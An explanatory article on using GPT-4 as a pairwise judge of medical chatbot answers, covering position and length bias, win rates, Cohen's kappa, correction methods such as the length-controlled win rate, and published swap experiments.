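# GPT-4 as a judge between two medical answers: position bias, length bias and the reliability of its verdicts

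## How a GPT-4 judge chooses between two medical answers

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assesses answers written by other models or by people. Researchers who compare medical chatbots often use a pairwise form, in which the judge sees a patient's question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges and found that models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, served as judge most often. Much of the earlier work used the GPT-4 family, which OpenAI released between March 2023 and April 2025.

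A study's main result is usually a total over hundreds of verdicts, so its reliability depends on how GPT-4 reaches each one. A verdict can change with the order of the two answers or with their length.

### Why medical answers are hard to grade

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but open questions don't have one. Suppose a patient asks two chatbots, "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" Ibuprofen is an over-the-counter painkiller and lisinopril is a common blood-pressure drug. The first chatbot replies in two sentences: "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure and, taken with it, can strain the kidneys, so ask your doctor or pharmacist before you use it. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is usually a safer choice for pain." The second gives the same advice in five paragraphs, about 300 words, and adds how lisinopril works, which other painkillers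 belong to ibuprofen's class and how to measure blood pressure at home. The long answer is accurate, but the extra material doesn't change what the patient should do. A doctor could accept either answer, or many others worded differently.

Researchers have often scored medical answers by their similarity to a reference answer. The metrics BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that two texts share, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so that synonyms count as close. Li and colleagues point out that none of these metrics measures medical correctness. "Ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril" and "Ibuprofen is not safe with lisinopril" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Two clinically identical statements can also get very low BLEU and ROUGE scores, according to *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025).

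Metrics that score an answer by its similarity to a reference have performed poorly in tests on medical text. In *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, BERTScore gave sound and false conclusions nearly the same scores. Conclusions by o4-mini scored 0.835 when it worked from the right studies and 0.840 when it worked from negated versions. *MORQA* (2025) compared ROUGE with human ratings of open-ended medical answers, and most of the correlations were below 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

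Similarity scores still have some use. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) reports that, for answers from 28 AI systems on 100 patient cases, automatic metrics ranked whole systems more reliably than they judged single answers. Averaging over 100 cases presumably cancels much of the noise in individual scores.

Expert opinion is the better standard, but it is slow and expensive to collect, and each new chatbot requires another round. The same study needed about 25,000 human annotations for its 2,800 answers. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024) compared only four pairs of models on 100 questions each, but with six criteria and two doctors per question, it needed 4,800 votes.

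An LLM judge is meant to approximate a doctor's opinion without involving a doctor. It can grade each answer alone, which researchers call pointwise scoring, or compare two answers. Grading requires the judge to separate a 7 from an 8 consistently across hundreds of answers, while comparing only requires it to decide which of two answers is better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of the method, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued that pointwise scoring may miss subtle differences between two answers. They also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Comparison has drawbacks too. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six chatbots to 378 for 28, and the winner of a pair may still be a bad answer.

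### From prompt to verdict

A judgment begins when a script fills in a template. The default template from Zheng and colleagues contains a fixed instruction, the user's question and the two answers, in that order. It labels the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" and leaves out the chatbots' names. Suppose the short ibuprofen answer is A and the long one is B.

GPT-4 is instructed to compare the answers impartially, considering their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It is also told to disregard their order, their length and the assistants' names. These instructions are hard to follow together in the ibuprofen case, where the long answer has more depth and detail because it is longer.

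GPT-4 then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the instruction, both answers and the reply so far. It starts with a short explanation, perhaps that both assistants warn about the kidneys and that B says more about blood pressure. It ends with A, B, or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. The script finds the letter and, if it is A or B, looks up which chatbot wrote that answer and records a win for it.

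Hosseini and colleagues adapted this template for medicine. Their prompt tells the model to act as an expert medical evaluator and asks for six separate verdicts, on correctness, helpfulness, risk of harm, reasoning, efficiency and demographic bias. Efficiency means giving accurate medical information without leaving out important facts or adding extraneous ones. Each verdict can be "response_a", "response_b", "tie" or "neither", with "neither" meaning that the two answers are equally bad. On risk of harm, the judge names the riskier answer, not the better one. The ibuprofen pair could easily tie on correctness, with the long answer winning on helpfulness and the short one on efficiency, which a single overall verdict would not show.

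The two templates also differ in whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict. Zheng and colleagues ask for the explanation before the verdict letter, so the model produces its verdict from text that includes the explanation. Hosseini and colleagues ask for a structured reply in which each verdict comes before its reason, so the reason can only justify a verdict the model has already given.

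A judge can also get a verdict wrong on a question that it can answer correctly by itself. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a logic puzzle about fruit prices, which it solved when asked directly. When it was shown two wrong answers to the same puzzle, it called both accurate and picked the clearer one. In 20 judgments on ten mathematics questions, it accepted an incorrect answer 14 times under the default prompt and 3 times when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand. In medicine, a confident wrong answer could similarly mislead the judge, even when the model can give the right advice by itself.

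### The 80% figure from general chat

Much of the method's standing goes back to Zheng and colleagues' report that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The researchers wrote 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding but not medicine, and collected answers from six models. They then asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to pick winners. The researchers acknowledge that their paper largely neglects safety.

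The agreement figure also depends on which votes count. For the opening question of each conversation, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 85% of the time when the researchers excluded ties, which left 859 of 1,343 votes. By the same measure, people agreed with one another 81% of the time, and two random judges would agree 50% of the time. When the researchers kept the ties and counted as a tie any GPT-4 verdict that changed with the order of the answers, agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters fell to 66%, compared with 63% between people and 33% for random judges.

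GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, against 81% between people, doesn't show that it judges better than they do, because the two rates aren't directly comparable. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The researchers therefore also measured how often an individual person matched the majority vote, which was 90% excluding ties, and they treat this as the ceiling for GPT-4.

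Agreement rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for closely matched ones to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Two competent answers to the ibuprofen question fall at the low end of that range. Pointwise scoring did about as well as comparison when ties were excluded (85%) but worse when they were included (60%), so comparison helps mostly when the answers are close in quality.

### Four models under one name

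"GPT-4" can refer loosely to any of four models. The original appeared in March 2023. In November 2023 OpenAI previewed GPT-4 Turbo, which could take in more than 300 pages of text at once, cost a third as much per unit of input and followed fixed output formats more reliably. GPT-4o followed in May 2024 and, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text. GPT-4.1 came in April 2025, available only through OpenAI's programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that it scored 87.4% on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, compared with 81.0% for GPT-4o. A model that follows instructions better might also obey the request to ignore length, but IFEval does not test that.

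Each model has one or more dated versions, and a methods section needs to name the version used. The shutdown dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, with January 2027 taken from a later edition.

| Model | Dated version | Shutdown in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
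| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that the October shutdown went ahead. OpenAI listed gpt-4-1106-preview under both March and October, and a user in the developer-forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that it had already been shut down in March.

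Once OpenAI shuts down a model, it no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI has never published the weights of its GPT-4 models (the numbers that make up a trained network), so outside researchers cannot run their own copy. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity, but researchers repeating a study cannot ordinarily count on this. Anyone can still recount the verdicts saved from a study. But if researchers send the old prompts to a newer model and get different verdicts, they cannot tell whether the first study was wrong or the difference comes from the change of model.

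OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as a replacement for gpt-4-0314, but it has also scheduled the original GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 for the following month. The GPT-4o version that Hosseini and colleagues used, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, remains available until 14 January 2027.

### Win rate and Cohen's kappa

Studies usually condense their verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons that one source of answers wins, with each tie counted as half a win:

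win rate = (wins + ties ÷ 2) ÷ comparisons

Suppose a judge compares long and short answers to 100 medical questions. The long answers win 55 times, the short ones win 30 times, and 15 comparisons end in a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, the long answers' win rate is (55 + 7.5) ÷ 100, or 62.5%. Some researchers drop ties instead, which gives 55 ÷ 85, or about 65%. When ties count as half, very different results can produce the same win rate. Answers with 50 wins and 50 ties score 75%, and so do answers with 75 wins and 25 losses, even though the first set never lost.

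A win rate describes the judge's preferences. To find out whether someone else shares them, researchers compare verdicts pair by pair, and raw percentages can mislead here because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a doctor each pick the long answer half the time, they would both pick it by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both pick the short one in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80% of pairs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

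The same 80% agreement is slightly worse than chance if both raters pick the long answer 90% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa drops to about −0.11. A judge and a doctor who both nearly always favour long answers will agree often, whether or not they prefer the short answer in the same cases.

Hosseini and colleagues reported that two judge models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed on 71% of verdicts. Chance would give 37%, so their kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.55. This basic form of kappa treats all disagreements alike, whether one model calls a tie and the other picks a winner or the two pick opposite winners.

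### Three meanings of reliability

In a paper about a GPT-4 judge, "reliable" may mean that the judge gives the same verdict when the comparison is repeated, that it chooses the same answer when the order of the two is swapped, or that it chooses the answer clinicians would choose. A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Repetition stability is the share of verdicts that stay the same when researchers run the same prompt again. It can be below 100% because a language model normally picks each token partly at random. In November 2023 OpenAI added a "seed" setting to reduce this variation, but promised consistent output only "most of the time".

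Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same answer when their order is swapped. A judge that always replied "A" would have perfect repetition stability but a position consistency of zero, since it would pick the short ibuprofen answer in one order and the long one in the other. Repeated runs in both orders are needed to distinguish the two properties. Hosseini and colleagues ran each judge six times on every batch of questions, three times in each order.

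Measuring a judge's agreement with clinicians requires clinicians to judge the same pairs of answers. A judge that always picked the longer text would choose the long ibuprofen answer on every run and in either position, so it would pass both of the other tests perfectly. More runs of the same judge cannot show whether a doctor would make that choice. Doctors also disagree among themselves about which of two answers is better, so how often the judge agrees with a doctor means little unless it is compared with how often doctors agree with each other on the same pairs.

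## Calculating what order and length do to a verdict

Simple arithmetic can show how far the order and length of two answers could move a GPT-4 judge's verdict, and which of the usual precautions would help. A judge picks answer X over answer Y with a probability that depends on how good the answers are, which comes first and which is longer.

### Quality, order and length in one formula

These influences are easier to combine as log-odds than as percentages. If X wins with probability p, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, and 73.1% gives log-odds of 1. Negative log-odds mean that X is more likely to lose. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), turns log-odds z back into a probability.

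The model is then a sum:

log-odds that X wins = quality + order + length

The quality term is positive if X is the better answer. The order term is positive if X is in the position the judge favours, and it changes sign when X and Y swap places. The length term is positive if X is the longer answer and the judge favours length. It keeps its sign after a swap because X is still the longer answer.

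With only the quality term, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. *DIAL* (2026) traces order terms in such models back to Davidson and Beaver (1977). *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fitted versions with order and length terms to the verdicts of LLM judges. Both also added a term for a judge's preference for models from its own family, which the simple formula leaves out.

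Because the terms add as log-odds, the same bias shifts the chance of winning most when the answers are close in quality. An order effect of 0.6 raises a 50% chance of winning to 64.6%, but it raises a 95.3% chance only to 97.3%. Order therefore affects the verdict more when GPT-4 compares two competent answers to a patient's question than when it compares a good answer with a terrible one.

### The same pair in both orders

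Suppose X is somewhat better than Y (quality 0.4), the judge favours whichever answer comes first (order 0.6), and the answers are equally long (length 0). These values are invented, and measured effects differ between judges and tasks.

When X, the better answer, comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, so it wins 73.1% of the time. When X comes second, its log-odds are 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it wins only 45.0% of the time.

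Averaging the two orders gives X a win rate of 59.1%, slightly below the 59.9% it would have without any order effect. Coming first adds 13.2 percentage points to X's win rate, and coming second subtracts 14.9. The second change is larger because the same step in log-odds changes a probability more when that probability is near 50%.

The gap grows quickly with the size of the bias. Liu and colleagues showed that, for answers of nearly equal quality, averaging both orders shrinks the apparent quality difference by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second when the two are equally good. In the example, D is 0.291, so the quality difference of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.37. If the judge picked the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, D would be 0.8 and only 36% of the difference would remain. X's average win rate would then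 be 53.6%, although X would be as good as before. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which a judge always picks the first answer and so makes all answers look equally good.

Averaging has no such effect on the length term. If X were also the longer answer and the judge added 0.3 for length, X would win 78.6% of the time in first place and 52.5% in second. The average would rise from 59.1% to 65.5%, and swapping the answers would not reveal that length caused the increase.

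### The conservative tie rule

Researchers who judge both orders need a way to combine two verdicts into one. Zheng and colleagues used a conservative rule in which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and any conflict counts as a tie. If the two runs are independent, the chance of each combination is the product of two probabilities:

| Winner when X is first | Winner when X is second | Chance | Result under the rule |
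|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.731 × 0.450 = 32.9% | X wins |
| Y | Y | 0.269 × 0.550 = 14.8% | Y wins |
| X | Y | 0.731 × 0.550 = 40.2% | Tie |
| Y | X | 0.269 × 0.450 = 12.1% | Tie |

The two kinds of conflict add up to 52.3%, so a tie is the most likely result even though X is better. If X and Y were equally good, the share of ties would be only slightly higher, at 54.2%. A tie from conflicting verdicts shows that the order of the answers or random variation changed the verdict. It doesn't show that a doctor would consider the answers equivalent, so a study that reports many such ties between two chatbots has not shown that they give equally good advice.

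Ties become rarer when the quality gap is large. Raising the quality term from 0.4 to 2 lowers their share to 24.0%. In experiments, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that judges were much less consistent when the competing answers were close in quality (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*).

How researchers treat ties can matter more than the rule itself. Counting each tie as half a win gives X 32.9% + 26.15%, or 59.1%. This equals the average of the two orders because a pair with conflicting verdicts gives X one win in two runs. Dropping the ties instead gives X 32.9 ÷ (32.9 + 14.8), or 69.0%.

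The figure is higher because the odds of two wins against two losses are the product of the odds in each order, so the log-odds add up to 1.0 + (−0.2) = 0.8. This sum cancels the order effect but counts the quality difference of 0.4 twice. A reader who sees a win rate of 69.0% without the number of ties would think X is much further ahead than it is.

The table also assumes that the two runs are independent. This would be reasonable if the judge's verdict on a given pair varied a lot from run to run, but GPT-4 usually repeats its verdict when given the same prompt again. Most of the variation then comes from differences between questions, and if X wins on a question from second place, it would also win from first place.

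In the limiting case, suppose that the judge never varies and that 73.1% and 45.0% are the shares of questions on which X wins in each order. X then wins both times on 45.0% of the questions, Y wins both times on 26.9%, and the remaining 28.1% are ties. Dropping the ties gives X a win rate of 62.6%, while counting each as half a win gives 59.1%. Real judges presumably fall between the two cases, which is a good reason to report wins, losses and ties separately.

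### Measuring sensitivity to order

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, defined three measures that help to separate a judge's order bias from its random variation. To calculate repetition stability, they divide the number of times each prompt's most common verdict appeared by the number of runs, and then average over all prompts:

repetition stability = average of (count of the most common verdict ÷ number of runs)

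If three runs produce "A", "A" and "B", that prompt scores two thirds. With three runs and two options, this is the lowest possible score, because at least two runs must agree. A judge that flipped a coin would average 0.75. GPT-4's score of 0.97 on general questions is high, but closer to chance than it may seem.

Position consistency measures how often the judge gives the same verdict before and after the answers are swapped. A tie in both orders counts as consistent, but a win in one order and a tie in the other does not, so a judge can score lower without ever reversing its choice. In the worked example, position consistency is 32.9% + 14.8% = 47.7%.

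Nearly all of the inconsistency behind that low figure in the example comes from random variation rather than position bias. Without the order effect, X would win 59.9% of the time in either position, yet two independent runs would still agree on only 51.9% of pairs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, the share of pairs whose verdict fails to reverse properly after a swap, combines systematic position bias with this kind of randomness.

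Preference fairness measures the direction of the bias. Shi and colleagues count the inconsistent pairs in which the judge leaned towards the first answer (P, for primacy) and those in which it leaned towards the second (R, for recency). They weight each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

raw score = R × R ÷ (R + P) − P × P ÷ (R + P)

The raw score simplifies to R − P, the number of conflicts that favour the second position minus the number that favour the first. Preference fairness rescales this score so that −1 means the judge always picks the first answer, 1 means it always picks the second, and 0 means it leans neither way. In the example of 100 pairs, about 40 conflicts favour the first position and 12 favour the second, so the raw score is −28 and preference fairness is −0.28.

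If order had no effect, the two kinds of conflict would be equally common and preference fairness would be zero, however noisy the judge was. This makes preference fairness the cleaner measure of position bias in this simple model. It can still miss a bias that changes direction, because a judge that favours the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half would also score zero. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 slightly favoured the second answer on one benchmark and the first on another, so pooling different tasks could hide an effect present in each.

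### Random order and repeated runs

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. An alternative is to judge each pair once, in a random order, which Zheng and colleagues say can work at a large scale. In the example, X would come first about half the time, and its expected win rate would be 59.1%, the same as with both orders.

Random ordering usually leaves only a small imbalance. Among 100 questions, the number on which X comes first would typically differ from 50 by about five, which would move its win rate by 1.4 percentage points. Ordinary sampling error in 100 verdicts is several times larger. The effect is far bigger in a study that always puts the same chatbot first, where X would score either 73.1% or 45.0% depending on its position.

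Random order keeps position bias out of the average but not out of individual verdicts, because each verdict still comes from one order. X loses 55.0% of its comparisons when it is shown second. This matters when researchers use individual verdicts, for example to find the questions on which a chatbot gave the worse medical advice. Some of those questions would be on the list only because of the order in which the answers were shown.

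Running the same order many times doesn't correct position bias. If the judge picks Y in 55% of single runs when X is in second place, the majority verdict of 101 runs will be Y about 84% of the time, so repetition makes the wrong verdict more likely.

Adding more questions does not remove the bias either. If X always comes first, 100 verdicts would put its win rate at 73.1%, give or take about nine percentage points. With 10,000 verdicts the margin would be less than one point, and the interval would lie well above the unbiased figure of 59.9%. Katoch and colleagues make the same point about chatbot leaderboards, where more comparisons only narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate. Repeated runs are useful when they cover both orders, as those of Hosseini and colleagues did.

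### Reweighting the two positions

Some judges give a probability for each answer as well as a verdict, and researchers can use it to correct the order effect directly. Liusie and colleagues proposed the following formula, where p is the judge's probability that the first answer is better:

adjusted p = αp ÷ (αp + 1 − p)

The researchers choose the weight α, a positive number, so that the first and second positions each win half the time over the whole set of comparisons. A value below 1 makes it harder for the first answer to win. Multiplying the odds by α adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can cancel an order term that is the same for every pair.

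In the example, the right weight is e^−0.6, or 0.549. When X comes first, its probability falls from 73.1% to 59.9%. When Y comes first, Y's probability falls from 55.0% to 40.1%, which again leaves X with 59.9%. The two orders now agree, and the small loss from averaging is gone.

Liusie and colleagues point out that reweighting is equivalent to moving the threshold for a win. The first answer now needs more than 1 ÷ (1 + α), which is 64.6% here, instead of more than 50%. X gets 73.1% when it is shown first, which is enough to win. Y gets only 55.0% when it is shown first, so X wins in both orders.

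The method assumes that the answers in the two positions are equally good overall. This is true by design if every pair appears in both orders, and roughly true if the order is random. If the better chatbot always came first, making both positions win equally often would remove its real advantage. A single weight also cannot correct for a judge that favours the first answer on some kinds of question and the second on others.

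A related approach can work with one run per pair. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) estimates the order effect from the average probability that the judge assigns to the first answer. In the example, that average is 64.0%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.577, close to the true value of 0.6.

Either method needs some care with GPT-4 because Zheng and colleagues' template puts the explanation before the verdict. The explanation may have all but settled the choice by the time the model reaches the verdict letter, so the letter's probability can be close to 0 or 1. When only text is available, Liusie and colleagues suggest sampling several replies and using the share that picks the first answer. This requires more calls, so researchers might as well make at least some of them with the answers swapped.

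### The length-controlled win rate

Showing the judge the same pair of answers in both orders separates the effect of order from that of quality. Length can't be swapped this way, so researchers have tried to estimate its effect by regression. The best-known version is the length-controlled win rate, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 general instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The answers appear in random order, so the regression has no order term.

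For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the regression is:

log-odds that m wins = (θm − θb) + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation) + (ψm − ψb) × γx

The first term, θm − θb, is the general advantage of the model over the baseline. It is the same for every instruction.

The second term is the effect of length. The length difference is positive when m's answer is longer, and dividing it by the standard deviation of such differences puts it on a common scale. The tanh function then flattens large values. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so making a long answer even longer changes the term little. The coefficient φ, which the researchers estimate separately for each model, measures how strongly length is associated with winning.

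The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. Some tasks suit the baseline better than others, so each instruction has its own difficulty, γx, and ψm − ψb lets models differ in how much that difficulty affects them. Dubois and colleagues estimate γx once from all the models and keep it fixed, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term, convert the remaining log-odds for each instruction into a probability, and average:

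length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

Suppose that, on one question, the regression gives the longer answer log-odds of 0.405, or a 60% chance of winning, and that the length term contributes 0.300 of this, as it would if the answer were one standard deviation longer and φ were 0.394. Deleting the length term leaves log-odds of 0.105, or a 52.6% chance. This removes most of the answer's lead without shortening the answer or asking the judge to reassess it.

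The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if m scores 52.6% against b, then b scores 47.4% against m. Simpler corrections, such as dividing by length, generally lose these properties.

A developer could also game the regression by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters and leaving its best ones intact. The model would then lose almost exclusively when its answers were short, so the regression would attribute the losses to length, and removing the length term would inflate the model's score. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model before length. The penalty reduces the gain from this trick but doesn't eliminate it. Even without cheating, the metric remains somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's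 length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as the requested length changed.

### When the extra length is useful

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred one answer to the other if the two had been equally long. That hypothetical makes sense if the extra words are padding, as they mostly are in the original ibuprofen example.

But suppose the long answer also warns that ibuprofen is riskier for people who take a diuretic (a "water pill") along with lisinopril, because the three drugs together can injure the kidneys. The short answer leaves this out. A doctor might prefer the long answer for that warning alone, and including the warning necessarily makes an answer longer.

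The regression uses only the length difference and the verdict. If a chatbot's longer answers often win because they contain warnings like this one, φ will be large, and removing the length term will also remove the credit for the warnings. Suppose that, of the 0.300 in the example, 0.200 is deserved credit for the warning and 0.100 comes from the judge's preference for long answers. A fair correction would remove only the 0.100 and leave the answer with a 57.6% chance of winning. Removing the full 0.300 leaves it with 52.6%.

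*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what judges reward into "desirability", which includes correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which depends on length. This division is awkward in medicine. The diuretic warning, for example, adds information, but leaving it out could also make an answer unsafe.

More data may not separate the effect of length from that of quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proved that comparisons alone cannot do so if every answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length. An advantage of 0.405 could be 0.105 for quality and 0.300 for length, or 0.405 for quality and nothing for length, and both splits predict the same verdicts. In the paper's experiments, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split. The order effect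 can be separated from quality because the same two answers can be shown in both orders.

Dubois and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving each model one quality term instead of a separate one for every answer. They can then compare a model's results when its answers are relatively long and when they are relatively short. In effect, this assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones after accounting for the instruction's difficulty. A medical chatbot that writes more when there is more to warn about would violate this assumption. Xu and colleagues found that a length correction did harm on a set of summaries where human raters tended to score the longer ones higher.

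One proposed design separates the effect of length from that of quality by writing the same content at two lengths. When the judge compares the two versions, the quality terms cancel, leaving only the length and order terms. For the ibuprofen question, both versions would contain the diuretic warning, but one would use more words. If the judge still favoured the longer version by 0.100 after averaging out the order, researchers could subtract that amount to isolate the credit for the warning. Making sure that the two versions are medically equivalent is difficult and probably needs a clinician.

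Clinicians could also judge the original pairs. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes regressions that can include both the length difference and whether a person or an LLM gave the verdict. Letting the length effect differ between the two groups would show whether length sways GPT-4 more than it sways doctors. If length contributed 0.300 for GPT-4 and 0.200 for the doctors, the excess would be 0.100. This comparison assumes the doctors' preference for longer answers is justified, but some of it may not be, since people can also mistake length for thoroughness.

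## Controlled experiments on general questions

The worked examples used invented values for the order and length effects. To measure the actual effects, researchers change a single feature of a comparison, such as which answer comes first, and ask the judge again. They have mostly done this with general questions, software designs and news summaries. The results from 2023 and 2024 are partly of historical interest, because OpenAI has since shut down the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo that produced them.

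### Swapping the answers in 2023

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 would pick the same answer when they swapped the order of two answers. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer each of their 80 opening questions twice, producing 80 pairs of very similar answers. Neither answer in a pair had a built-in advantage, so a judge that ignored order would have no reason to favour either position.

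GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 52 of the 80 pairs (65%). Order affected its verdict on the other 28, where it favoured the first answer 24 times and the second 4 times, a preference fairness of −0.25. The other two judges were less consistent, GPT-3.5 at 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 at 24%.

One published example shows that GPT-4's explanation can change along with its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. GPT-4 compared two chatbots' descriptions of business etiquette in Japan and called whichever came first more detailed. It pointed to answer A's advice on dress when A came first, and to answer B's advice on titles and eye contact when B came first. Both explanations cited real content, so either would look reasonable to someone who had seen only one order.

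Telling GPT-4 to ignore order made little difference. Zheng and colleagues tried a shorter prompt without this instruction or the request for an explanation, and consistency fell only from 65% to 62.5%, a difference of two pairs. It fell to 51% when they asked for a numerical score for each answer instead of a winner.

The test was hard by design, since some of the paired answers were almost impossible to tell apart. GPT-4 was more consistent when the answers came from different models. Its verdicts were consistent on 67.5% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model not trained for conversation.

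A month earlier, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested whether the order of two chatbots' answers could by itself change which one won. They compared ChatGPT with Vicuna-13B, an open model, on 80 questions. They told the judge to score both answers from 1 to 10 and not to let their order affect the result. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second. The verdicts from the two orders conflicted on 37 of the 80 questions.

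The paper's abstract reports a more dramatic figure, that Vicuna could beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions, but this was with ChatGPT as the judge. ChatGPT strongly favoured the second answer, and Vicuna's win rate rose from 2.5% when its answer came first to 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favoured the first answer, but less strongly.

GPT-4 gave Vicuna a 92.5% win rate against a weaker model, Alpaca-13B, in both answer orders. Four of the 80 verdicts still changed when the order was switched, but the changes cancelled out. Equal win rates in the two orders therefore don't prove that the individual verdicts are stable.

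Three of the researchers also judged the Vicuna and ChatGPT answers. A single GPT-4 verdict matched their majority on 52.7% of the questions, while the individual researchers matched it on 71.7% on average. The researchers' figure is inflated because each one's own vote counted towards the majority.

Asking GPT-4 to explain before scoring raised its agreement with human judgments to 56.5%. Averaging six such runs with the answers in one order raised it to 60.9%, and splitting the six runs between both orders raised it to 62.5%. The last gain is about one question in 80, so this is weak evidence that balancing the order brings GPT-4 closer to human judgment than extra runs alone.

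### Fifteen judges and the quality gap

Shi and colleagues repeated the swap test on a much larger scale, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues' set of 80 questions) and DevBench (software-design tasks). On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B, which gave 2,400 pairs, each judged in both orders. The table shows the three GPT-4 models' results. A negative preference fairness means the judge leaned towards the first answer.

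| Judge version | Benchmark | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| gpt-4-0613 | DevBench | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (Turbo) | MT-Bench | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (Turbo) | DevBench | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | DevBench | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

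GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were less consistent than the older GPT-4 on both benchmarks. None of the 15 judges exceeded 82% on MT-Bench.

GPT-4's position consistency of 82% is well above the 65% that Zheng and colleagues measured on the same questions. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4, but the difference in the answers probably matters more. Zheng and colleagues paired two answers from the same model, while many of the 30 models in the later study were clearly better or worse than Vicuna. Position consistency depends on the answers being compared as well as on the judge.

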